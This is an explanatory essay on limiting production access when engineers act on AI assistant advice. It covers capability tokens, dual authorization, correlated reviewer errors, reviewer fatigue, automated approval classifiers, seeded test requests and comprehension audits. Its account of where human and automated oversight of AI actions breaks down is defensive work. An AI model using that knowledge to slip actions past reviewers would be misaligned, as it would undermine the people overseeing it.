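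*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a design for AI agents in which a program can check a signed token's signature without contacting the issuer. Before the action runs, a gateway also checks whether the issuer has revoked the token and how many uses remain. Those checks need up-to-date records, which the gateway might not be able to reach during an outage. It would then have to either block the repair or risk accepting a revoked token. That risk may be reasonable for restarting a replica, but not for deleting data.

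A revocation may also arrive just as the action starts. Xu and colleagues record both events in the same ledger, so the system can always determine which came first.

### Tokens in systems built on roles

Most cloud systems grant access by role, and the permissions they delegate to other software are often almost as broad. OAuth, a widely used standard for delegating access, describes permissions with labels called scopes. Surapani and colleagues note that a scope such as "files.read" does not specify which files the task needs or how many times the holder may read them. A newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can describe a single transaction. *AGENTCAP* stores its capabilities in the widely used JSON Web Token format. Suitable formats therefore exist, but the services that receive the tokens must also enforce the extra details.

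A company could enforce permissions for one specific action itself by placing a gateway between its staff and the cloud provider. The gateway would hold the role that allows restarts, check the engineer's token and send the command. The engineer would have to give up that role, because otherwise she could bypass the gateway.

This arrangement recreates some of the conditions at Tymshare, because the gateway holds broad authority and acts for people who have less. If the gateway checked that the token was valid but took the target's name from a separate part of the request, someone with a valid token for replica-2 could restart the primary database. To prevent this, the gateway should take both the operation and the target from the token.

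Hardy warned that systems which added capabilities to older mechanisms "sometimes suffered more from the combined disadvantages" than they gained. He thought capabilities should be the foundation of the whole system. He was not neutral, because he worked for Key Logic, which developed an operating system of that kind. But the gateway shows that the concern is real.

Most companies could not replace their cloud provider's access control. But they could keep read-only roles for diagnosis and use tokens for the few changes with a wide blast radius, where the engineer can name the operation and the target before she acts.

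## Approval by a second reviewer

Prepared lists of permitted repairs cover only familiar problems. For an unfamiliar change that could cause widespread damage, a company can require a second person to approve it before the system grants permission, as AWS did when it made peer review mandatory for production access. How much this protects against bad advice depends mainly on what the second person sees and how many other requests they must review.

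### How two-person approval works

Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, in *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020), call this multi-party authorization. At the online shop, it might work like this:

1. The night engineer asks to delete the standby marker on the order database.
2. The access system recognizes a command that needs a second person, holds the request and alerts an approver.
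3. The approver reads the request and accepts or refuses it.
4. If the approver accepts, the system records both names and issues a permission for that deletion.
5. The database checks the permission and runs the command.

Barrett and colleagues list preventing mistakes as one benefit of approval by a second person. Approval also deters malicious employees, forces an outside attacker to compromise or fool a second person, and leaves a record for later investigation. NIST describes its control AC-3(2), "Dual Authorization", more narrowly, as a defense against insider threats. The organization chooses which commands need approval from two authorized individuals, and NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. Rotation might help with honest mistakes too, because two people who always approve each other's work probably stop reading it closely. NIST also tells organizations to consider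 the risk of requiring two people when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response.

An approval can be broad or narrow. An approver might let an engineer join a group that has access to production, which Barrett and colleagues consider useful for unusual work that no prepared procedure covers. But the approver then accepts whatever the engineer does next, including acting on an AI assistant's later suggestions. If the approver instead accepts a single request to a small tool that does one thing, they can have "much more confidence in precisely what they are authorizing". As a middle option, an engineer undoing a bad change in an emergency could work through a monitored gateway where a colleague approves each command.

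Approvers also have to be able to refuse. Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may hesitate to reject a suspicious request from a manager, a senior engineer or someone standing at their desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a decision to a security team afterwards, or having an independent auditor review some approvals. Both remedies come too late to stop a harmful command, but they may make the next approver more willing to refuse.

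### Why independence matters

The approver adds safety only by catching mistakes that the engineer missed. If each misses 30% of faulty commands and their misses are independent, 9% (0.3 × 0.3) get past both, so together they catch 91%. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives the same example and cautions that people who check the same work are rarely independent.

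If each person misses a share p of the faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

share that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 19.5% of faults (0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21), more than twice the earlier 9%. The approver then misses 65% of the faults that the engineer missed (0.195 ÷ 0.3), instead of 30%. With a correlation of 1, the approver misses every fault that the engineer missed, so the approval only adds delay.

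The 0.5 correlation is an assumption, but some correlation is likely if both people read the same AI explanation. If the assistant wrongly says that nobody needs the old change records, the error can mislead them both. In *Minimal Oversight*, Azevedo (2026) finds a similar weakness in a mathematical model of AI systems that check one another. When several checks depended on one source and that source failed, quality fell by 29% where their results came together.

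Two reviewers who work independently can still miss most dangerous commands if each reviews poorly. If each missed 86.4% of them, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, both would miss about 75%.

#### Experiments with pairs

Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much a second person helps. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews followed wrong automated directives as often as people working alone. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. In it, 144 students performed simulated flight tasks, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. A monitoring aid told them when to respond to gauges and to their position on a map. Six of its directives were wrong, and the participants knew that the gauges and map were always accurate.

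On average, participants followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives, and having a second crew member made no difference. Adding the word "Verify" to each directive didn't help. Training that described automation bias and the errors it causes reduced the average to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling people only that they must verify directives was less effective.

This is discouraging, but the second crew member was not an approver. Both people watched the same screen, only the pilot pressed the buttons, and the co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to work on. The arrangement is more like having a busy colleague at the next desk than needing that colleague's consent.

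Cymek found a large benefit from having two people inspect the same material one after the other. Participants searched blurry images, made to resemble mammograms, for a rare letter E. In the first experiment, where the second inspector did not see what the first had marked, pairs found 70.9% of the targets, compared with 39.8% for people working alone. The pairs also raised more false alarms, which in production would mean rejecting sound repairs.

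In Cymek's second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks they believed a colleague had made. A script placed the marks, correctly at first, but marked nothing in the last quarter of the task. The second inspectors spent less time on each image than the first inspectors did. Even so, pairs found about 67% of the targets in the last quarter, compared with 36% for people working alone, so seeing a colleague's results did little harm.

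An approver on call may do worse than Cymek's second inspectors. In an earlier study she describes, second checkers who had other tasks to do at the same time cut their effort substantially when they could see a reliable colleague's verdicts. Cymek's participants also saw only marks, with no persuasive explanation of why the unmarked areas were safe. An approver who reads the assistant's reasoning does get that kind of explanation.

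### What an approval should cover

Payment law offers a good model of what an approval should cover. Under Article 5 of EU Regulation 2018/389, a person making an online payment must be aware of the amount and the payee. The code that authorizes the payment must be specific to both, and the payment provider may accept it only for the original amount and payee. Because of this requirement, called dynamic linking, a criminal who obtains a code for a €20 payment to a bookshop can't use it to send €2,000 to someone else.

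An approval for a production change could work the same way, with the expected effect in place of the amount:

| Part of the approval | Online payment | Night engineer's request |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Transfer money | Delete a standby marker |
| Target | The payee | The order database's standby |
| Expected effect | The amount | Disk space becomes free, and the standby needs rebuilding |

The effect is the hardest part to supply, because a command's text often doesn't reveal it. Software could work out the effect of this deletion by comparing the records it would remove with the last record the standby received. Many commands will have no such check. For those, the approver should see that the effect is unknown, which is a good reason to ask a specialist.

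As with the restart token, the effect of a request can change while the request is pending. If it does, the approval should lapse, just as a payment code fails if the amount changes.

Repairs often take several commands, and approving each one separately would be slow. Payment rules let one authentication code cover a batch of payments. *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, from the European Banking Authority, explains that this code must be specific to the total amount and the specified payees. An approver could likewise accept a fixed list of three commands, and the approval would become invalid if anyone added a fourth or changed a target.

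The description must come from trusted software, for the same reason that someone approving temporary elevation shouldn't rely on the assistant's explanation. Even a truthful description from the assistant can mislead. It might describe the deletion as "removing old records for an offline standby" without mentioning that the standby still needs them.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) found that AI reviewers caught 98% of harmful requests when trusted software displayed the action, up from 30% without it, but also refused 16% of similar harmless requests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes, in a draft standard, that a person who approves each important action of a bank's AI agent must see the specific resource the action will affect. Under that standard, the night engineer's approver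 would have seen which standby was involved, but not that the shop would lose it.

Barrett and colleagues describe showing requests for very risky operations on a secured phone as well as on the engineer's computer. This guards against an attacker who has taken over company workstations, but not against bad advice if the phone displays the assistant's own description of the request.

### How more approvals can reduce safety

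A company that has had an incident may respond by requiring approval for many more actions. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to show how this can backfire. In the simulation, a program gives each action of an AI agent a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a human reviewer. The reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first C reviews and then gets worse:

reliability after ℓ reviews = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

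With a capacity C of 25, a reviewer who has handled 60 requests catches a dangerous one 30% of the time. If the program had let 20 harmless requests through without review, the reviewer would have handled only 40 before the dangerous one and caught it 70% of the time, because each unnecessary request reduces the attention left for later ones. But the program will also let some dangerous actions through, so sending too few requests for review is risky.

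Turan applied the model to 125 actions, chosen to include many hard cases, of which he had labeled 83 as needing approval or blocking.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The simulation shows that more approvals can reduce safety, but not that they usually do. Turan assumed how a reviewer's accuracy declines and did not measure it in people. He was too optimistic in assuming that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, and too pessimistic in assuming that a tired one never recovers after a break. Anthropic's testers did catch fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but their initial catch rate was much lower than that of Turan's simulated reviewer. A production approver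 who gets one request a day might never tire in this way but could still start approving out of habit.

The best share of actions to review also depends on who decides what counts as dangerous. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, they agreed only moderately. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. A company therefore has to decide which actions need approval before it can tell whether its approvers are doing well.

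#### Where to spend limited review

Azevedo has a theory of how to divide limited oversight among types of task. Under its assumptions, reviewed work should focus on tasks an AI gets right about 75% of the time, because review of nearly perfect work rarely finds anything and very poor work needs redoing anyway. The 75% figure depends on a particular formula for the cost of oversight, which Azevedo tested mainly in simulations, but the general advice to focus on uncertain cases is sensible.

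Uncertainty alone is a poor guide to which production requests an approver should see first, because some mistakes do far more damage than others. In the earlier model of risk, the expected benefit of reviewing an action is roughly w × c × L, where w is the chance that the advice is wrong, c is the approver's catch rate and L is the loss. Suppose advice to restart a replica is wrong 25% of the time and causes a loss of 1, while advice to delete data is wrong 2% of the time and causes a loss of 100. With the same catch rate, reviewing the deletion has eight times the expected benefit. Approvers should therefore see the more uncertain requests first only when the potential losses are similar.

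Review can also hide how bad the advice is. In one of Azevedo's examples, an AI is right 66.7% of the time and a reviewer corrects 70% of its errors, so 90% of the finished work is right. A manager who sees only the finished work might conclude that the AI no longer needs a reviewer. To avoid this, a company should record which requests approvers refuse and why, and judge the AI on its uncorrected advice.

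At the hypothetical company where 2% of AI suggestions are wrong, even an approver who saw every request would only reduce the error rate to 1.72% if they caught 14% of the wrong ones. To reach 1%, the approver would have to catch half of them. If approvers can't catch that many, the company needs to narrow the permission instead of adding more approvals.

### Choosing the reviewer

A senior colleague is the obvious choice, and Amazon reportedly planned to require senior approval for AI-assisted changes by less experienced staff. Someone who knows the database well may recognize that deleting the marker will leave the shop without its standby. But experts are scarce, so they receive the most requests and may tire or fall behind. The engineer may also check less herself if she expects an expert to find any problem. Cymek cites interviews with healthcare staff in which weaker personal responsibility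 and deference to authority emerged as risks of double-checking medication doses. Seniority also gives little protection when a senior engineer follows AI advice and a junior colleague has to approve the change.

A colleague who has not seen the advice may be a better check, even if they have no more experience. Before revealing the requested command, the company could show this person the alert and the state of the system and ask what they would do. If they suggest enlarging the disk, the two engineers have a reason to discuss why the assistant recommended deleting records. The method works only if the colleague answers without putting the alert into the same assistant, which many engineers would now do first.

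Independent diagnosis takes longer than reading a request, and two sound repairs may differ, so disagreement doesn't always mean one is wrong. For most requests, a quicker version might be enough. The approver could see the command and the trusted description of its effect, make a provisional decision, and only then read the assistant's explanation. They would then have their own answer to compare it with, as the participants in the West Point experiment did.

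An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, answers within seconds at any hour and isn't intimidated by a manager. It can also check facts that a person might skip, such as whether a backup finished successfully. However, it may make the same mistakes as the assistant if both use the same model or rely on the same outdated documents. Its errors are also consistent, so if it accepts a harmful command once, it will probably accept it every time.

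### Whether to let a machine decide

A company can use an automated reviewer to advise a human approver or to make the final decision. The best argument for letting it decide is that human approvers perform badly. In Anthropic's study, requiring a tester's approval as well as the classifier's would barely have raised the catch rate. If a human approver adds almost nothing, the approval mainly creates delay and a misleading record that somebody checked.

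Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that people must stay involved because a request often leaves out what the user wants and which risks are acceptable, and even a perfect model could not recover information that nobody gave it. They also warn that whatever misled the first model may mislead the model judging it. They describe users who face constant prompts as "OK-button machines" and don't claim that current approvals work well.

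Wang and colleagues also cite industry practice. In April 2026, 15 of the 21 agent systems they examined asked people to approve actions as they arose, and none relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. That evidence is already dated, because Claude Code, one of the products they discuss, has since made its automated classifier the default on most subscription plans.

Their point about missing information applies to only some production decisions. Whether the standby still needs its records is a factual question, and software can answer it more reliably than a tired manager. But suppose the disk will be full in ten minutes, customers will then be unable to order, and the only quick repair destroys the standby. Someone has to decide whether staying open justifies a few hours without a standby. That depends on the company's priorities, so a person responsible for the shop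 should decide unless the company has settled the matter in advance.

Accountability is another reason for the second reviewer to be a person. NIST's control requires approval from two authorized individuals, so an organization that follows its wording can't count a program as one of them. A company that lets a program approve changes should at least name the person who sets the program's rules and answers for its mistakes.

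The case for automation is much stronger for refusing requests than for approving them. A wrong refusal delays a repair, and a person can overrule it, whereas a wrong approval may destroy data. A company could therefore let an automated reviewer block any request or pass it to a person, but approve by itself only changes that are narrow and easy to undo. This would also leave human approvers with fewer requests. It is close to Wang and colleagues' recommendation to combine automated filtering with human judgment where it matters most.

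Wrong refusals still delay repairs during an outage. If the automated reviewer refuses too many sound repairs, engineers will learn to overrule it without thinking, as they do with any other prompt.

### Testing reviewers with known-bad requests

A company can't learn its approvers' catch rate by waiting for real mistakes. At the hypothetical company with about 20 elevation requests a month, approvers would see a harmful one only about once every three months. If they approved it, the company might not find out until something broke.

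Airport security has a similar problem, because weapons in luggage are extremely rare. As Cymek explains, X-ray systems at checkpoints insert fake images of threats into the scans. A company could likewise insert known harmful requests into the approval queue. Good candidates are variations on past mistakes, such as deleting a marker that a standby still needs or giving a whole department access to customer data.

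The approval system would secretly record that the request is a test and present it like any other. A refusal would count as a catch. If the approver accepts the request, the system would count a miss, issue no permission and explain the mistake. The software that issues permissions should itself block the action, so that a display error on the approver's screen can't let it through. As a further precaution, the request could name a realistic target that doesn't exist in production.

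The queue also needs unusual but safe requests, so that a reviewer who refuses everything doesn't get a perfect score. The company could give the same set to an automated reviewer and compare how often each reviewer approves unsafe requests and refuses safe ones. That would be a better basis for choosing between human and automated review than results from another company's coding agent.

A company that tests approvers with two harmful requests a month sends them only 24 a year. If approvers catch 12 of them, the measured catch rate is 50%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 69%. The company can use that estimate to judge whether its approvals are nearly worthless, but not to rank individual approvers.

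Testing also changes the catch rate it measures. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, and two tests a month would raise the share of harmful requests from about one in 58 to one in nine. Approvers would probably become more alert, which is why airports use such tests, but their catch rate could fall again if the tests stopped. More tests would also tire approvers and delay real requests.

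Telling approvers about their misses may help. Before their programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom said that finding a made-up citation "snapped me out of it" and was a reminder to check things. The researchers could not tell how long this effect lasts. But if a company punished approvers for misses on tests, they would have a reason to refuse anything unfamiliar, and engineers would wait longer for urgent repairs.

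Between tests, the company can look for warning signs in its approval records, which takes less work than another test. Under Hsu and colleagues' draft, a bank's claim that people approve an agent's actions fails if the logs show "reflexive acceptance". Approving a complicated change after two seconds would be a sign of this. To check whether approvers can also resist pressure from senior staff, the company could send some of the known-bad requests in the name of a senior manager who has agreed to take part.

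## Requiring people to understand what they run

Two-person approval relies on someone else to notice what the engineer missed. A company could instead give her access only if she shows that she understands the change. Access control has always assumed this understanding without stating it, and the requirement would make it a rule that someone can check. But people can understand one aspect of a change well and another badly, so the rule has to specify what they must know.

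### Three levels of understanding

An engineer may know why a fix works, what it will change, or how to undo it. These can be very different kinds of knowledge, as the night engineer's command to delete the standby marker shows.

| Level | Question | Correct answer for the standby marker |
|---|---|---|
| Why it works | Why will deleting the marker free disk space? | The database keeps old change records for the standby. Without the marker, it stops keeping them. |
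| What it will change | What else will be different afterwards? | The standby can't catch up, so the shop has no working standby. |
| How to undo it | How would you restore the previous state? | A new marker won't bring the records back. Unless the shop has another copy of them, someone must rebuild the standby. |

The engineer could have explained why the command would free space, because the assistant had correctly told her, but she didn't know what it would do to the standby. If asked how to undo it, she would probably have said she could create the marker again, which sounds reasonable but is wrong. A company that asked her only to explain the fix would have let her go ahead.

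Safety depends most on knowing what a command will change. An engineer who knows all its effects can decide whether they are acceptable, even if she can't explain the mechanism. Knowing how to undo the command protects her if she has misjudged the effects, though this matters less when the tool can reverse the change itself. If she knows the command can't be undone, she has a good reason to look for an alternative, such as enlarging a full disk instead of deleting files from it.

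Knowing why a fix works matters mainly when the diagnosis is uncertain. An engineer might correctly predict that restarting a slow replica will briefly interrupt searches, yet miss the failing disk behind the slowdown. If she understood why restarts help, she might first ask what was making the replica slow. But requiring that understanding for every command would rule out many harmless repairs. A reasonable rule would require staff to know what any change with a wide blast radius will do and how to reverse it. They would also have to explain why the change works, but only if a wrong diagnosis could do lasting damage.

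### How AI help affects understanding

A randomized trial published by Anthropic suggests that people often don't pick up this knowledge while working with an assistant, which is a reason for companies to test staff. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers two programming tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once. All wrote Python at least weekly, but none had used Trio. Half could consult a chat assistant that saw their code and could write complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

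Developers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The gap was statistically significant (p = 0.010) and fairly large, at 0.74 standard deviations. The assistant did not make people significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

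Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
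| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The two developers with the best scores worked much like those who had the assistant write everything, except that they asked about the code afterwards. They took less than five minutes longer on average. Asking questions would be a quick way to preserve understanding, but the groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the developers who asked more questions may already have been more curious or capable.

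*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss when 54 computer science students built a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code, while others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The students with the agent produced better code faster but did much worse on questions about their own code.

The exception was questions about what would happen if a piece of the code changed. The agent's users did not do clearly worse on these. They are the closest to asking what a command will change, so the result is mildly encouraging. But the students could see the relevant code and no other system depended on their game, whereas the night engineer's mistake concerned a second machine that the command didn't mention.

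With the agent, students who knew little about web development submitted code as accurate as that of more knowledgeable students, but they understood it less well. This matters for permissions because a manager may widen an engineer's access after a series of successful repairs. If an assistant suggested those repairs, they are weak evidence of what the engineer could do when the advice is wrong.

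The two studies differ on whether asking for explanations helps. In Balepur and colleagues' study, the six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64% on the comprehension questions, about the same as students who copied the task instructions into their prompts. Students who phrased their requests in technical terms averaged 74%. These groups are also small, but a company shouldn't assume that someone who asked for an explanation understood it.

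Both experiments used single sessions, and neither measured harm to a live system. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled studies repeatedly find unassisted ability flat or reduced after AI help, but that this does not prove AI is eroding learning at scale.

### Loss of practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the human-factors researcher Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes away the routine work that keeps operators in practice but leaves them responsible for abnormal situations, so they need more training than before. Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, applies her argument to on-call engineers, who will face the hardest incidents with less experience if AI tools resolve the routine alerts. He predicts that the average repair time will fall while complex incidents take longer to fix.

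Kalache offers no data for this prediction. He also works for Rootly, a company that makes incident-response software and helped develop the kind of simulation he recommends. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of developers, gives his argument some support. Respondents said that when they program with AI, they read less documentation, step through code with a debugger less often and talk problems over with colleagues less. They also said they more often lose track of what their code should do. But they reported finding and fixing bugs about as much as before, so they still get some of that practice.

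Bainbridge's argument applies less neatly to actions taken on AI advice than to full automation, because the engineer still runs the commands. But the engineer gets less practice at diagnosis, which she would need to recognize bad advice. Her understanding may also decline after she gets access, so a single test when she joins the night rota would not be enough.

### Explanations, quizzes and qualifications

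Software developers have begun to use the term "cognitive debt" for the gap between what a person or team understands about a system and what their work requires. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners. Many writers described a gap that stays hidden while the software works and appears when someone has to change or repair it. One warned that a ten-minute fix could turn into "a four-hour forensic investigation" if nobody understood the system.

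Proposed remedies include comprehension gates, which require developers to show that they understand AI-generated code before it goes further. In one version, developers must explain how a change normally works, how it could fail and why they chose that approach. Another source described setting up a coding agent to quiz developers and block commits (which save changes to the project's history) until they can explain the code.

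*Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open-source project behind the Rust programming language has gone further and banned "vibe-coded" contributions. The paper defines vibe coding as checking generated code by running it instead of reading it. This is much more dangerous on a live database, where running a command to test it may do the damage.

Before a production command runs, the access system could ask the engineer what will stop working and how she would restore it. But someone has to judge her answers, and if the assistant that gave the advice does so, it may accept answers that repeat its own mistake. Database specialists could write the questions instead, and software could check the answers against the state of the system. However, software that can check whether the standby still needs its records could also warn the engineer or refuse the command,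 which would be more reliable than testing her. Questions are therefore most useful for effects that software can't predict, though answers about those effects are also the hardest to mark automatically.

A company could also qualify people in advance for a class of operations, as airlines do. Kalache notes that US airline captains must complete recurrent training or a proficiency check every six months, with scenarios such as an engine failure during takeoff. At the shop, an engineer might have to delete a marker and rebuild the standby on a test copy, without AI, before getting the permission in production. This would teach her all three levels of understanding without delaying urgent repairs. It wouldn't prepare her for every unfamiliar fault, and trained people still make mistakes under pressure. Kalache describes an airline crew that misidentified an engine problem and crashed 117 seconds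 after the first warning.

Qualification could also cover how people use an assistant. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that safety engineering companies should assess the whole workflow, not just the AI tool. He describes one arrangement in which a person completes an analysis before asking the AI what is missing, so the AI can't narrow what they consider at the start. An on-call engineer could similarly write down a diagnosis before opening the assistant. Siddique's argument rests on a mathematical model, so it doesn't show how much this would help during an outage.

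Nobody appears to have published a trial of whether any of these requirements reduces incidents. Tavantzis and colleagues leave that to future research, and their sources are people who chose to write about the problem. The nearest evidence is a survey, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), in which people who read AI-generated code more carefully also reported accepting code with hidden bugs less often (ρ = −0.53). Only 25% of respondents said they thoroughly read every line before running it, compared with about half of those with at least eight years' experience. Experience could explain part of the correlation, and requiring people to read code may not make them read it carefully.

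### Comprehension audits

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) makes a more formal proposal for companies that develop the most advanced AI models and now have AI write most of their code. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and question the people responsible for it at short notice, in a meeting much like an oral exam. Staff could use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions. The auditors would try to establish what people understood when they approved the work, not what they had learned since.

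The required depth depends on the subject:

- **Deep understanding** covers the design, how the software behaves, and the process and decisions behind it.
- **Familiarity** is enough for the main findings and the analysis of results.
- **Limited understanding** is acceptable for the inner workings of AI models, which nobody in the industry can fully explain.

For each question, at least one of the people responsible must know the answer. The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A failure pauses any release that depends on the work until the team fixes the gap, and a unit that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release software. Staff or their managers can appeal to a review board, which may order a new audit by different auditors. The restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

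Auditors can check only a sample. If a share f of the work would fail and they choose n pieces at random, then:

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure, but if only 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. So audits are much better at revealing that a whole organization no longer understands its systems than at finding the occasional engineer who doesn't understand a command.

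A company could adapt this to production by sampling wide-reaching changes from the access log and asking the engineers what each one changed and how they would have reversed it. The hypothetical company with 20 elevation requests a month would have about 60 such changes every three months, so 17 audits would cover more than a quarter of them. If a team did badly, the company could suspend the team's permission for that class of operation until its members had retrained.

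An audit comes too late to stop the command it examines. Bodkin and colleagues expect people to be more careful if they know they may be audited, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable checked automated advice more thoroughly. Bonuses had inconsistent effects in Beck and colleagues' experiment, which gives some reason to doubt that audits would work this way. Nobody has piloted the audits, and Bodkin and colleagues regard their use in ordinary software engineering as a subject for further research.

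### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that an engineer can copy a fluent explanation from the assistant. Testing people without AI should prevent this, but a ban on AI is hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did, despite stricter warnings. The researchers then changed recruitment platforms and used screen recordings to verify compliance. An engineer facing an outage has more reason to cheat than those participants had, so a supervised test on an ordinary working day is more credible than an explanation typed during an outage at two in the morning. Even an honest engineer may have thoroughly learned a wrong explanation, so the test should cover the system itself and not just the assistant's account of it.

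Tests also slow down urgent work. Suppose the hypothetical company added a three-minute check to each of its 20 monthly elevation requests, and this stopped a quarter of the 0.344 wide mistakes it would otherwise make each month. The checks would take an hour a month and prevent about one wide mistake a year, or roughly 12 hours per mistake prevented. That would be worthwhile if the check did stop a quarter of them, but the true share could be close to zero. Qualifying people beforehand takes staff time but avoids the delay during an outage.

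Another objection is that experts already run tools they don't fully understand. A database specialist can use a backup program without knowing how it compresses data, but she knows what it does to the database and how to restore a backup, and she has probably seen it fail. A sensible requirement would cover that knowledge but not the compression method. Tavantzis and colleagues similarly see the problem as understanding too little for the work at hand, not as failing to understand everything. They add that a gap in one person's knowledge need not matter if a colleague can fill it. That colleague has to be available before a live command runs.

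A strict rule could also prevent useful work. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI lets them do, and 36.9% described work they couldn't do before. A company that banned everything its staff couldn't do unaided would lose much of that benefit. It could avoid most of the loss by letting people experiment freely on test copies and applying the rule only to production changes that could cause widespread damage.

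Finally, a test can make it easier for the company to blame an engineer for damage from a command she confirmed she understood, even if the permissions it granted were too broad. Bodkin and colleagues would prohibit retaliation against people who do badly in an audit, and Tavantzis and colleagues recommend keeping comprehension scores at team level so that staff don't hide what they don't know. A company that qualifies individuals for access needs individual results, but it can keep them out of performance reviews and offer training to anyone who fails.

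### The EU's competence requirement

The EU's AI Act has a competence requirement, though it would rarely apply to someone like the night engineer. Article 26 requires organizations that use high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 requires the systems to be designed so that those people can understand what the systems can and can't do, but as Bodkin and colleagues point out, it doesn't specify how much they must understand.

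The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists high-risk uses that include safety components of critical infrastructure, such as transport, and tools for hiring or credit scoring. A general assistant that suggests database commands to an online shop is not on the list, though an AI used as a safety component in a power network might be covered.

The duty has not yet taken effect. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure and hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products.

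Even where the duty applies, it concerns the AI system the person oversees, not every system the AI's advice might affect. An engineer could know that assistants sometimes make things up and still not know that the standby needs its old records.

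## Limiting what production tools can do

Qualifying engineers and having colleagues approve their commands both depend on someone judging an action correctly. A company can rely less on that judgment by replacing the open command line, where staff can type anything their accounts permit, with a small set of operations that do little harm when used wrongly.

### Small operations instead of a command line

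Engineers have traditionally managed a server by opening an interactive session, which lets them do nearly anything the operating system allows. Barrett and colleagues point out that engineers mostly use these sessions for a few well-defined jobs, such as installing a package, changing a configuration file or restarting a program. A company can offer each job as a separate function with fixed inputs and grant permission for each function separately. The night engineer might have had one function for listing what was filling the disk and another for enlarging it, but none for deleting a standby marker.

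A restricted operation applies the same checks every time anyone runs it, whereas someone has to issue a single-use token for each repair. It also leaves a more useful log, which might show that an engineer enlarged a disk by 200 GB rather than only that she opened a session. But someone has to build and maintain every operation, and an unfamiliar fault may need one that nobody has built.

### One change from request to reversal

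Suppose the shop's pages slow down one night because its 200 web servers are waiting too long for the database. The assistant suggests cutting the longest wait from ten seconds to one. This is bad advice, because some payment checks take two or three seconds. From a command line, the engineer could change every server at once. With a restricted operation, the change would go through six steps:

1. The engineer chooses "change database wait" and enters the service, the new value and the alert number. The form has no field for any other command.
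2. The tool checks that her role allows the operation, that the value is within a permitted range and that nobody else is changing the same servers.
3. It previews the effects. The change will reach 200 servers, and 3% of the past hour's database requests took longer than a second and would have failed.
4. It records the old value and applies the new one to four servers, which handle 2% of customers.
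5. It compares failed checkouts on those four servers with failures on the other 196.
6. If the four do clearly worse, it restores their old value and cancels the rest of the change. Otherwise it continues with larger groups.

A five-minute trial of the bad setting does about as much harm as running it on every server for six seconds. The harm is limited even if nobody recognizes that the advice is wrong. The preview gives the engineer a chance to notice the mistake, but the 3% figure doesn't show that many of the failures would be payments.

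Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar sequence in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of AI used to run online services. They caution that a successful reply from a system doesn't show that the service has recovered. The tool therefore has to measure checkouts as well as confirm that the setting changed.

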